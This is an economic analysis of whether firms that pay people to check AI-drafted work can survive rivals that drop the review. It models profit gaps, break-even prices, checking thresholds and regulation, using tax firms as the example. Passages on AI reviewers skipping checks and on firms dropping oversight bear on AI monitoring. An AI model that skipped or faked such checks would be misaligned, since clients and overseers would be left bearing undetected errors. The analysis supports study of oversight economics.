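In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the equation to argue that competition for limited resources is not enough to produce evolution. He stressed that the pace of evolution depends on covariance, not correlation. A characteristic can predict fitness almost perfectly and still spread very slowly if the differences in fitness are tiny. This distinction also separates the effect of noise from that of slope, because more noise weakens the correlation between a firm's oversight and its growth but doesn't change the covariance.

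Yudkowsky accepts that markets select for competence, because incompetent companies go bankrupt. But much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and a chief executive cannot be copied into a subsidiary when the company spins one off. If a company's descendants barely resemble it after about four generations, selection cannot build on older traits. Genes, by contrast, are copied with roughly one error per hundred million DNA bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage can persist for the 768 generations it needs to spread. Another gene that depends on it can then arise.

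Yudkowsky compares companies to stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be in the sky tonight, which is a kind of selection. But long-lived stars don't pass their longevity on to new stars, so we shouldn't expect stars to develop complex mechanisms for burning longer. Yudkowsky thinks the complex parts of a company come mostly from people designing them, and that bankruptcy adds only a little further selection.

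Gwern Branwen makes a similar case in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Companies in the same business differ greatly in efficiency for long periods, yet the best ones do not clone themselves and take over one industry after another. A new division often lacks whatever made its parent successful, and even the parent may not stay the same as it ages. Branwen also points out that a bankruptcy is a single result of millions of decisions, and does not show whether the fatal one was a bad hire or the wrong city for the head office. Similarly, a tax firm that employs accountants to check its AI may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the accountants.

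In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for evolving complex structures, but important results can come about without such structures. He imagined tiny robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit shuts the copying off. If a mutation leaves one robot's descendants without a working circuit, they can multiply without limit. That takes only one step of selection. In his other example, which needs no mutation, space colonists race outward, and a type that is very rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier just because it spreads faster.

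Dropping oversight is a change of this simple kind. The unsupervised tax firm uses the same AI system as its rival and has only removed the people who could stop the system. Poor inheritance is also less of an obstacle, because an existing firm can gain market share without producing offspring, and it's easy to open a new office without accountants. Oversight is harder to reproduce, so careless copying is more likely to destroy it than to create it. As the overseen firm expands, it has to find more people who understand tax, give them enough time and let them refuse a filing. If it gets any of this wrong, it may end up with accountants who spend forty seconds on each return.

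Even with Bostrom's reply, selection can be slow. The robots without a working circuit have an enormous advantage because they keep multiplying after the others stop, but a tax firm that saves 3 percent of its revenue has only a small one, and even a single step takes as long as the formula gives. Chance can also eliminate a useful change while it is rare. In biology, by Yudkowsky's figures, a new mutation with a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population. Dropping oversight can still spread among firms because many owners can think of it independently. If each attempt had the same 6 percent chance, fifty attempts would leave less than a 5 percent chance that none succeeded.

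### How long the gap has to last

One of Yudkowsky's conditions applies even to a single step. The connection between a characteristic and growth has to persist while selection acts. For oversight, this means the profit gap must last and stay in the same direction.

AI changes quickly compared with the times in the first table. Developers release stronger models several times a year, so the unsupervised tax firm may be using a different system long before its advantage shows up in market share. The new system may make fewer errors, which would leave its rival's accountants with less to catch and raise the net cost of employing them. It may also help them check each return faster, which would lower that cost. A firm that gains share this year because its rival's oversight is expensive may therefore not have the same advantage in five years.

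When the gap changes from year to year, the logarithm of the ratio of market shares rises by b times the sum of the yearly gaps. Suppose b is 0.31 and unsupervised firms start with half the market. A gap of 40 points that lasted three years and then vanished would raise their share to about 59 percent, leaving overseen firms with about two-fifths of the market. If oversight then saved firms as much each year as it had cost them, for another three years, the shares would return to where they started.

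A widening gap has the opposite effect. With the same slope, unsupervised firms take about 280 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of the market if the gap stays at 5 points. If the gap starts at zero and widens by one point every year, they would take about 53 years, with most of the change in the second half. In the first decade, the overseen firms' share would fall only from 90 percent to a little under 89.

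## How large the cost gap could become

A weak link between profit and growth protects overseen firms only while the profit gap, Δ, stays modest. The gap could become large if AI makes everything except human oversight nearly free.

The most detailed public figures on what checking costs come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations, from accountants to concierges, turned pieces of their own work into tasks for AI models. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

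### One task, with and without review

On the 220 tasks in the main comparison, a human expert took 404 minutes on average, which costs $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's draft took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 did the same tasks for about $0.76 each, or 1/474 of the expert's cost.

Suppose first that every draft is good enough to send to the client. An overseen firm pays about $87 for the draft and its review, and an unsupervised firm pays 76 cents for the draft alone. If both still charge the old price of $361, their margins are 76 percent and nearly 100 percent, so Δ is about 24 points. This calculation treats wages and AI as the only costs. If the old price were twice as high, to cover rent and other overheads, the gap would be 12 points.

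Human review makes up 99 percent of the overseen firm's cost on these tasks, so cheaper AI would hardly change the gap. If GPT-5 were free, both firms would save the same 76 cents, and Δ would still be 24 points. The ratio between their costs, now about 114 to 1, would grow without limit as the cost of AI approached zero, but that matters only once the firms' prices fall toward their costs.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) defines a similar ratio for software, the "Verification Tax", as the cost of testing, reviewing, securing and reworking AI-written code divided by the cost of generating it. Review costs alone would put GPT-5's ratio at 113 on the GDPval tasks. The ratio rises whenever AI gets cheaper, even if reviewers work the same hours, so a high Verification Tax can accompany a small profit gap. *Beyond Code Generation* points out that a low ratio can also be a bad sign if the firm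 achieved it by approving drafts without reading them.

The 109 minutes is a rough guide, because it is the time experts took to grade a task they had not graded before. An accountant who sees similar returns every day would be faster, but one who has to trace every figure to a client's receipts might be slower.

### When drafts fail

GPT-5's drafts beat the expert's own work only 39 percent of the time. If an expert reviews each draft and redoes the task from scratch when the draft fails, then

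cost per task = AI cost + review cost + (1 − w) × expert's cost

where w is the share of drafts that pass. For GPT-5 this gives 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do everything. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the cost is (AI cost + review cost) ÷ w, or about $222, and the saving is 1.63 times by Patwardhan and colleagues' figures.

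Some evidence suggests that these sums are realistic. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used recorded times for experts who did GDPval tasks with AI's help. They took about 23 percent less time than experts working alone, a speedup of 1.3 times, which is within the range of 1.12 to 1.39 that the GDPval formula had predicted for GPT-5.

The unsupervised firm still pays 76 cents, whether the draft is good or not. Its cost advantage is now 61 percent of the $361 price, or 85 percent if its rival gives up on the AI after one failed draft. These figures don't subtract any losses from the large amount of bad work the unsupervised firm sends out. Oversight costs about $222 per task and catches a failure on 61 percent of tasks, so it breaks even if a failed draft would cost the firm about $363, almost exactly the loss from refunding the fee.

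Models have improved a lot since then. When GDPval came out, the best model matched or beat the expert on 47.6 percent of tasks. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 did so on 84.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). These rates count ties, whereas the formula's 39 percent counts only wins, so they aren't strictly comparable with it. But a firm would presumably accept a draft as good as an expert's, so the 84.9 percent figure is more useful.

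AI still costs little per task on this kind of work. Zeinali and colleagues paid about $1.92 a task for the open model GLM 5.2. The next table uses $2 a task for every model after GPT-5. It assumes that review catches every failure and that the expert asks for new drafts until one passes. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Model | Drafts that fail | Overseen firm's cost per task | Oversight's cost, in points of the $361 price | Loss per failed draft at which oversight breaks even |
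|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | $222 | 61 | $363 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | $104 | 28 | $670 |
| Better model | 1% | $89 | 24 | $8,700 |
| Much better model | 0.1% | $88 | 24 | $86,000 |

The cost estimates may be too low, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the expert takes over after a single failure, the cost with GPT-5.5 is $143.

As the drafts improve, oversight gets cheaper, but the losses it prevents fall faster. Suppose a failed draft costs the firm $1,000 on average. Oversight then saves the firm about $390 a task with GPT-5 and about $50 with GPT-5.5. With a model that fails 1 percent of the time, oversight costs the firm a net $77 a task, or 21 points of the price. So the 24-point gap applies to a future in which AI is so reliable that checking it prevents almost no losses, at least on the firm's own books.

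An average loss can hide a few very expensive failures. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes, but they did ask another group of experts to rate the model drafts that had lost to a human's. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar," and in 23 percent of ratings the expert preferred the model's draft. But about 29 percent of ratings were bad or worse, and roughly 3 percent were catastrophic, for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

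That puts catastrophic drafts at no more than about 1.8 percent of GPT-5's output. If an $86 review caught all of them and did nothing else useful, it would break even if each draft would otherwise have cost the firm about $4,700. A tax firm that files a fraudulent return could easily lose more than that. If catastrophic failures have since fallen in proportion to other failures, GPT-5.5's rate would be under half a percent, and the break-even loss would be about $19,000 per draft.

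Newer models are better still, but harder to put in the table. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on an internal successor to GDPval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks current models against each other on the original tasks, but it doesn't measure how often an expert would reject their work.

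### Longer and messier work

GDPval tasks are easier than many real jobs because the instructions contain everything the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, leaves much more for the model to find. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a private equity deal. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 percent of the tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some scores, including Opus 5.5's, by blocking work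 in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but they don't explain the zeros in law.

On work like this, most of the drafts a firm sent out unread would be failures, and they would be expensive to produce. Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task, nearly 70 times what GPT-5 cost on GDPval. Oversight here is worth much more than it costs, because without it the firm would have very little to sell.

GDPval's best score rose from under 50 percent to 85 percent in about seven months. A similar rise on GDPx is possible and would move much of finance and law toward the lower rows of the table. A single firm will probably have both kinds of work for some time. The tax firm's AI may handle a shop's ordinary return almost perfectly but fail to follow the records of a business that has changed owners twice.

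### The error rate at which checking stops paying

The table uses a fixed review time of 109 minutes, but people can check for longer when they expect more errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a checker who chooses how long to look. An error in a draft takes κ minutes on average to find and R minutes to fix. If the checker misses it, someone later spends c minutes dealing with the consequences.

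When the AI makes an error in a share q of drafts, the first minute of checking has roughly a q/κ chance of finding one, and each find saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q is above

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes ten hours. A firm should therefore check its AI's drafts only if the error rate is above a threshold of 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 percent.

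When the AI's error rate q is above the threshold q†, the best checking time per draft is κ × ln(q/q†). This is about 12 minutes if the AI errs 10 percent of the time and about 4 minutes if it errs 2 percent of the time. In both cases the checker stops when the remaining chance of an error falls to 0.85 percent. A better model therefore makes the overseen firm faster but doesn't make its finished work more accurate until the model's error rate falls below the threshold.

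The benefit of oversight shrinks well before that point. Compared with not checking at all, checking for the best length of time saves about 42 minutes per draft when the error rate is 10 percent, but only 2.5 minutes when it is 2 percent. At 2 percent, a firm gains so little that slightly misjudging its own costs could lead it to stop checking.

The threshold also depends on who bears the loss from a missed error. If clients bear half of the ten hours, the firm's threshold doubles to about 1.7 percent. Checking an AI that errs 1.2 percent of the time would then be worthwhile for the firm and its clients together, but not for the firm alone.

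Review limits speed as well as cost. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes for a GDPval task and a reviewer needs 109 to check it, so a firm that reviews everything can't be more than about 3.6 times faster than an expert working alone, even if every draft is perfect. Without review, the firm can be 90 times faster. The cost figures above don't include what clients might pay to get their work the same morning.

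### How a firm could know when to stop

An owner who wants to stop checking the AI's drafts has to know that its error rate is below the threshold, q†, and the only way to find out is to check. Lijo calculates that a firm needs about 3 ÷ q† error-free drafts in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85 percent, the firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work without finding an error.

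At GDPval's review cost, 352 audits would cost about $30,000. A large accounting firm would hardly notice the expense, but a small one might, especially if it had to repeat the audits for each new model. The test is also hard to pass, since even an AI whose true error rate is half the threshold would have only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. If the firm loses a hundred hours to a missed error instead of ten, the threshold falls to 0.08 percent and the firm needs about 3,600 drafts without an error.

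Some owners will stop checking earlier because they trust the AI too much. Suppose an owner thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does. In Lijo's example, if the AI errs often enough to be worth checking even at the lower rate, this belief saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, which would appear as a gain in the firm's timesheets. But dealing with the extra errors turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

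Lijo found the same pattern in an experiment in which one AI model checked another's summaries of company accounts. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a planted error. The reviewing model missed none of them when Lijo told it the true rate, but when told that the rate was 3 percent, it usually checked nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of the summaries. The experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers, but many firms will be tempted to use AI ones.

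### Whether checking will get cheaper

In Lijo's model, better AI reduces the time people spend checking. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, conclude that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the same work as showing that effective oversight becomes "prohibitively expensive" to incentivize.

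An example with invented figures shows one way this could happen. A tax firm can't see how carefully an accountant reads, so it pays a bonus for each error caught. Reading a return carefully takes effort that the accountant values at $50. To make that effort worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $500 if one return in ten has an error, and at least $50,000 if one in a thousand does. The average payment is still $50 per return, but in the second case an accountant could read carefully for a whole season and earn nothing, and would want extra pay to accept that risk. A flat salary would remove the risk, but the accountant could then approve every return unread and still be right 99.9 percent of the time.

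Lijo assumes that the checker cares about the cost of missed errors as much as the firm does, as an owner who reads the drafts personally would. Bastani and Cachon assume that the checker is an employee, whose interests may differ from the firm's. On their account, oversight should be easier to maintain in a two-person tax practice than in a company with hundreds of reviewers, other things being equal. A large company can counter this, for example by planting known errors in some drafts to see who finds them. Bastani and Cachon also think that oversight costs less when people can predict where the AI will fail, since they can then ignore the rest.

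If these problems doubled the cost of review to $172 a task, the 24-point gap would become 48 points.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to stay expensive for a different reason. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing does, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They also expect people who can verify to become scarcer, because junior staff learn by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer of them will become experts. They argue that this makes it "privately rational" for firms to deploy unverified AI, while other people bear much of the risk.

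In their advice to companies, though, they expect that when raw output is cheap, firms will compete on whether customers can trust it, and that a firm able to guarantee its AI's work will have an advantage that is hard to copy. Such an advantage would shrink Δ. Zeinali and colleagues offer some evidence of a difference in quality. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the work of experts without AI about twice as often as it matched or beat the work of experts who used AI. However, an AI model judged the work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons where both gave a verdict.

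A firm could also have one AI check another, which wouldn't be human oversight but could leave people with less to read. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence because the two systems are likely to have the same blind spots. In Lijo's experiment, the problem was that the reviewing model often didn't look up the relevant lines. It corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. But Lijo had planted the errors, such as swapped digits and figures from another company, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that both models would naturally make.

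### Rising AI bills

Some evidence suggests that AI itself is becoming a major expense. *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reports that firms' AI bills are rising even as the price per token (a small unit of text) falls. A vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia said in April 2026 that computing for his team cost far more than the employees did (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). At OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day by September, and the figure for the heaviest tenth of users was more than $7,000 (Help Net Security, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*).

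These figures mostly reflect people giving AI more and longer work. It is less clear whether the same amount of work is getting more expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord finds moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is rising exponentially. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes this, finding that the cost of AI relative to human labor has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even with spending on each task capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, the length of task that AI can complete still doubles about every three months. On a $361 task, that cap would be about $11, far less than the cost of review.

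Raising the cost of AI has little effect on Δ at a fixed price, because both firms pay for it. If the draft cost $51 instead of 76 cents, both margins would fall by 14 points and the gap would still be 24 points. The ratio of the two firms' costs would fall from 114 to about 2.7, which would help the overseen firm if prices came down.

The volume of work matters more. If $600 a day bought drafts at GPT-5's price on GDPval, having experts read them all would cost about $68,000. At Opus 5.5's price on GDPx, the same money would buy about a dozen drafts, which would cost about $1,000 to read, or more if longer tasks take longer to review. In the first case no firm could afford to have people read everything, so firms would have to choose how much to check. Reviewing only the riskiest quarter of drafts reduces the 24-point gap to 6 points.

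### From one task to a whole firm

Most firms do much more than produce documents that an AI could draft. Suppose the tasks under review made up 10 percent of a firm's costs before AI, revenue was close to cost, and the other 90 percent of costs is the same in both types of firm. A 24-point gap on those tasks is then about 2.4 points for the whole firm. With the median Italian slope of 0.31, unsupervised firms would take about 590 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market.

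The tax firm is more exposed. If preparing returns made up 60 percent of its costs, the gap would be about 14 points, and the same shift would take about 100 years. If AI came to draft nearly everything a firm sells, the gap would be the full 24 points.

For the shift to happen in ten years, b × Δ (the slope times the profit gap) has to be about 0.44. The table shows how large the profit gap would have to be for different slopes, and how long the shift would take if the gap were the full 24 points.

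| Slope b | Gap needed for a ten-year shift | Years with a 24-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 439 points | 185 |
| 0.31 | 142 points | 60 |
| 0.45 | 98 points | 41 |
| 1 | 44 points | 18 |

A profitable firm has a margin between 0 and 100 percent, so the gap between two profitable firms is below 100 points. With a slope of 0.1 or 0.31, no gap between profitable firms is large enough to produce a ten-year shift. With a slope of 0.45, the unsupervised firm would need almost no costs while its rival barely broke even. A plausible gap could produce the shift only with a slope near 1, which few of the Italian and French industries had, and even then review would have to cost nearly twice as much as it did in GDPval. The gap can exceed 100 points if the overseen firm loses money, but that firm is then more likely to close than to shrink slowly.

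The measured slopes come from firms with ordinary differences in margin, and nobody knows whether they hold for a margin gap of 24 points or more. A firm with a very large margin might run out of clients to win, or it might attract so much capital that it grows faster than the slope implies. If the slopes do hold, differences in growth alone would not remove overseen firms within a decade, even if checking every draft costs as much as it did in GDPval and prevents no losses. With a slope of 0.31 and the full 24-point gap, overseen firms that start with half the market would still have about 32 percent of it after ten years.

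## When the cost of oversight becomes fatal

A firm can lose market share for decades and stay in business, as long as its price covers its costs. If the price falls below its costs and stays there, the firm eventually runs out of money, however weak the link between profit and growth. Whether a firm survives its spending on oversight can therefore depend on the price it gets for its product.

### The break-even price

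On the GDPval tasks, an AI draft costs 76 cents and an expert's review costs $86. If we again assume that every draft is good and the firms have no other costs, the overseen firm breaks even at a price of about $87, and the unsupervised firm at 76 cents.

| Price per task | Overseen firm's profit | Unsupervised firm's profit | Profit gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $361 | $274 | $360 | 24 points |
| $200 | $113 | $199 | 43 points |
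| $100 | $13 | $99 | 86 points |
| $87 | about zero | $86 | 99 points |
| $50 | −$37 | $49 | 172 points |

Both firms are profitable at $361 per task, but at $50 the overseen firm loses $37 on each task and can operate only until its reserves run out. One year's profit at the old price, if the firm saved all of it, would cover about seven years of losses at the same volume of work. If the owner spent the profit, the firm could close within months unless someone outside it covered the losses.

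A falling price also widens the growth gap between unsupervised and supervised firms, because Δ, the $86 review cost divided by the price, rises. With the median Italian slope of 0.31, unsupervised firms would take about 60 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market at a price of $361, but about 16 years at $100.

Rent and other overheads raise both firms' break-even prices equally. If overheads come to $100 a task, the overseen firm must charge $187 to break even and the unsupervised firm must charge $101. Only the unsupervised firm can survive at prices between those two, a range that is still $86 wide.

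Bad drafts raise both firms' break-even prices. The overseen firm has to pay for replacement drafts and review those too, while the unsupervised firm bears the losses, which can push its break-even price above its rival's. Suppose a draft costs $2 and 15.1 percent of drafts fail, as with GPT-5.5. The overseen firm then needs ($2 + $86) ÷ 0.849, or about $104, for each finished task. If each failure costs the unsupervised firm $1,000, it needs $2 + 0.151 × $1,000, or about $153. At a price of $120, only the unsupervised firm goes out of business. If the failure rate fell to 1 percent, the overseen firm would again be the one at risk, because it would need about $89 and the unsupervised firm only about $12.

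### How the price could fall

The price of a tax return can stay below $87 only when unsupervised firms have room for nearly all clients. Suppose a town's clients file 10,000 returns a year and its unsupervised firms can handle only 1,000. The other 9,000 have to go to overseen firms, which won't keep working at a loss, so the price stays at $87 or more. The unsupervised firms have little reason to charge much less, since they already have all the clients they can serve.

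Weak growth among existing firms therefore also delays closures. Even if overseen firms competed the price down to $87 by themselves, unsupervised firms would take about 14 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market at a slope of 0.31.

New firms could bring the price down much sooner, because a founder doesn't need past profits to open an office. At the old price of $361, existing unsupervised firms would need about 30 years to go from 1,000 returns to 5,000. Sixteen new firms with 250 clients each could add those 4,000 returns in one tax season.

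Garfield.Law, a law firm built around AI that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts, opened in England in 2025 with approval from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. It offered some letters for £2, too little to pay a lawyer to spend long on each one. But the regulator wanted to know how the firm would check the quality of its work, named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. So a low-priced AI firm can enter even the legal market, but if it is licensed, it may still have to keep some oversight.

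One approval doesn't show how common such firms are. Business statistics don't usually record whether people check a firm's AI, so they can't show how many new firms leave their AI unchecked or how far those firms have lowered prices.

Older evidence suggests that new firms grow quickly and then level off. Dosi and colleagues studied American businesses founded in 2004 and report that the median firm doubled its sales in its second calendar year, though part of that increase must come from comparing a full year with a partial one. Sales grew by about a quarter the next year, a tenth the year after, and hardly at all after that. By 2011 the median survivor had annual sales of about $179,000, equivalent to roughly 500 tasks at $361 each. If unsupervised firms followed the same path, supplying a whole market would take a great many of them, or a few exceptional ones.

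Difficulty finding clients may hold new firms back. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries in which producers' prices and quantities could be observed separately. New plants were about as efficient as established ones and tended to charge less, but demand for their output was much lower at any given price, and this gap closed slowly. A new tax firm with excellent AI and low prices may face the same problem if business owners are reluctant to leave an accountant they know.

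### Which firms close

Dosi and colleagues also recorded which of the new American firms went out of business. They left out firms that merged or were bought, since those are often successes. They ranked firms in fifths by profit margin and, separately, by productivity (value added per employee), and calculated the share of each fifth that closed in a given year.

| Fifth of firms | Closed, ranked by margin | Closed, ranked by productivity |
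|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Second | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Third | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Fourth | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Highest | 5.7% | 4.3% |

At these rates, about half of the least profitable firms would survive seven years, compared with two-thirds of the most profitable. Nearly a third of the firms that closed had margins in the top two-fifths.

When Dosi and colleagues controlled for size, year, industry and state, profitability had no significant effect on closure. It accounted for about 0.8 percent of the variation, while productivity accounted for about 6 percent. But their regression estimates a steady change in risk with each extra point of margin. In the table, the risk is clearly higher in the lowest fifth and nearly flat above it. A break-even threshold would produce that pattern, and this kind of regression could easily miss it.

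The threshold is blurred partly because owners differ in how little profit they will accept. According to research by Gimeno and others, reviewed by Dosi and colleagues, owners with more education and experience tend not to put up with poor results, while those who get a lot of personal satisfaction from the business are likely to carry on. An accountant who could earn $120,000 elsewhere may close a tax firm that makes $70,000 a year. Another may keep a less profitable firm open out of pride in filing correct returns. In the American data, adding owners' characteristics such as age, education and experience explained about 11 percent of the variation in closures, more than profit and productivity did.

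Firms' growth was linked to changes in their productivity, but their risk of closing was linked to how productive they were, and hardly at all to recent changes. A lasting drop in productivity might therefore slow a firm's growth for only a year but raise its risk of closing every year.

The extra risk was small, though. Dosi and colleagues estimated that a firm with half the productivity of another in its sector was about 12 percent more likely to close in a given year. If overseen firms needed twice as many employees for the same value added, and the average closure rate was 6.5 percent, about 6.9 percent of overseen firms would close each year, compared with 6.1 percent of unsupervised ones. If the clients of closed firms spread evenly over the survivors, this difference would take roughly 600 years to raise unsupervised firms' share of the market from 10 to 90 percent. The estimate applies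 to ordinary conditions, in which most firms can cover their costs, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if the price fell below the costs of every overseen firm at once.

The true effect of efficiency is probably larger. Foster and colleagues found that efficient plants charged lower prices, so earlier studies that measured productivity by revenue had understated how much both efficiency and strong demand help a plant survive. Value added per employee has the same flaw because it also depends on prices.

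Profit matters more for survival as firms get older, according to studies of French and British firms that Dosi and colleagues also review. The French study found that persistently poor results led to closure but temporary ones did not. Another study found that productivity reduced the risk of closure only in mature product markets, where firms compete mainly on cost. Services that rely on AI drafts are new, so the cost of oversight may become more dangerous to firms as these services mature.

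### Forty years of steel

American steelmaking is a well-documented case of a cheaper method displacing an older one. Integrated mills make steel from iron ore and coke in blast furnaces, while minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces and can be much smaller. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, followed the industry's plants from 1963 to 2002. Plants could not switch methods, so the old method could decline only if integrated mills shrank or closed.

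Minimills got about 7.5 percent more output from the same inputs, and their profit margins were about 4 points higher. After four decades they had about half the market. Their share of hot-rolled bar, a basic product that suited them, rose from 24 percent in 1977 to 81 percent in 2002. In 1997 they still had only about 15 percent of the market for the higher-quality sheet steel used for cars.

The change in hot-rolled bar was slow, but much faster than the profit–growth slope would suggest. It implies that minimills grew about 10 percentage points a year faster than integrated mills. With a slope of 0.31, a 4-point margin would have produced a difference of only 1.2 points. The average margin may understate the minimills' advantage in bar, and they passed on some of their savings in lower prices. But new plants and closures probably explain much of the gap between 1.2 and 10 points. Plants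 that opened between 1982 and 1992, mostly minimills, had 20 percent of the market in 1992, and plants that closed over the same period, mostly integrated mills, had held 18 percent in 1982.

The real price of steel halved between 1982 and 2000 as minimills spread. In the early 1980s, prices fell most for the products in which minimills were gaining share. Integrated mills closed mainly where they competed directly with minimills. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that a plant making only sheet in 1963 was 31 percentage points more likely to survive to 2002 than a plant making only bar, compared with an average survival rate of 33 percent. By the end of the period, the surviving integrated mills were on average as productive as minimills, largely because the least productive ones had closed or lost business to more productive ones.

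A tax firm could be in more danger than a steel mill, because an $86 review on a $361 task is a much bigger handicap than 7.5 percent, and opening an office costs far less than building a mill. Dosi and colleagues cite evidence that market share moves more slowly between firms in industries where entrants must make large investments they can't recover. But firms that keep human oversight might also find an equivalent of sheet steel. If AI can prepare ordinary returns but not complicated ones, firms that employ accountants could lose clients with simple records and keep the others.

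### What keeps the price above cost

A firm that keeps human oversight and has little competition, such as the only tax preparer in a remote town, can charge well above $87 and keep its accountants. Being remote protects it less if clients can send their records elsewhere. When Colombia cut its tariffs, the survival of its manufacturing plants came to depend more on their productivity. Cheap AI services sold over the internet could have a similar effect on local accountants.

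Clients may also pay more for checked work. If the unsupervised firm charges $50, its rival can survive by charging $87, as long as enough clients will pay the extra $37 for an accountant's review. At a premium of $86, the two firms would earn the same profit per task. But clients need some way to know the review took place. If the unsupervised firm can advertise "expert-checked" returns without checking them, the premium will probably disappear.

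A law that required every firm to check its AI's work would protect oversight even if clients wouldn't pay extra for it. All firms would then need to charge at least $87 a task, so no firm could gain a lasting advantage by charging $50. Clients would bear most of the cost through higher prices, and some would prepare their own returns.

The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, the start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm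 Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains the oversight duties. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, as reasons for the delay. Until December 2027, the Act's oversight rules therefore won't prevent a European lender that pays people to review its AI's credit decisions from facing a competitor that doesn't.

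The Act also leaves gaps. Preparing tax returns for businesses is not on the Annex III list, so the two tax firms could go on competing as before. The Act sets no minimum review time either, so a firm could appoint a qualified reviewer with the power to reject decisions, then send that person so many that each gets forty seconds. Unless regulators noticed and objected, the careful firm would still have higher costs than a rival that complied only on paper. Location is less of a gap, at least for developers, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any developer that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based.

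### When the reckless firm fails

If a firm that keeps costly human oversight can survive for years, so can a firm that recklessly goes without it, especially when its losses are rare. Suppose a firm handles 2,000 tasks a year and saves $172,000 by not having people review them. Each year it has a 5 percent chance of an error that costs $5 million, for an average of $250,000 a year, so oversight would more than pay for itself. But the firm has a 60 percent chance of avoiding such an error for ten years.

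The firm may also never pay the full $5 million. If it has $500,000 and goes bankrupt, the other $4.5 million falls on its clients and creditors. The average cost to the firm is then only $25,000 a year. Oversight then costs the firm a net $147,000 a year, although it would save money for the firm, its clients and its creditors combined.

The careful firm may run out of money before its reckless rival makes a serious error. If the price falls to $50 and the careful firm has reserves for seven years, there is about a 70 percent chance that the rival will not have made a serious error by then. With dozens of unsupervised firms in the market, the failure of one would hardly affect the price, because the others could take its clients. People might not learn much from a failure either. About 6.5 percent of new American firms closed each year for all sorts of reasons, and another 5 percent failing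 each year could easily be blamed on bad luck or poor management.

If the unsupervised firms all used the same AI system, many of them could fail in the same year, and the price might then recover. That would help only the firms with human oversight that were still open. Those that had closed would have to start again and find accountants who still knew how to check a return.

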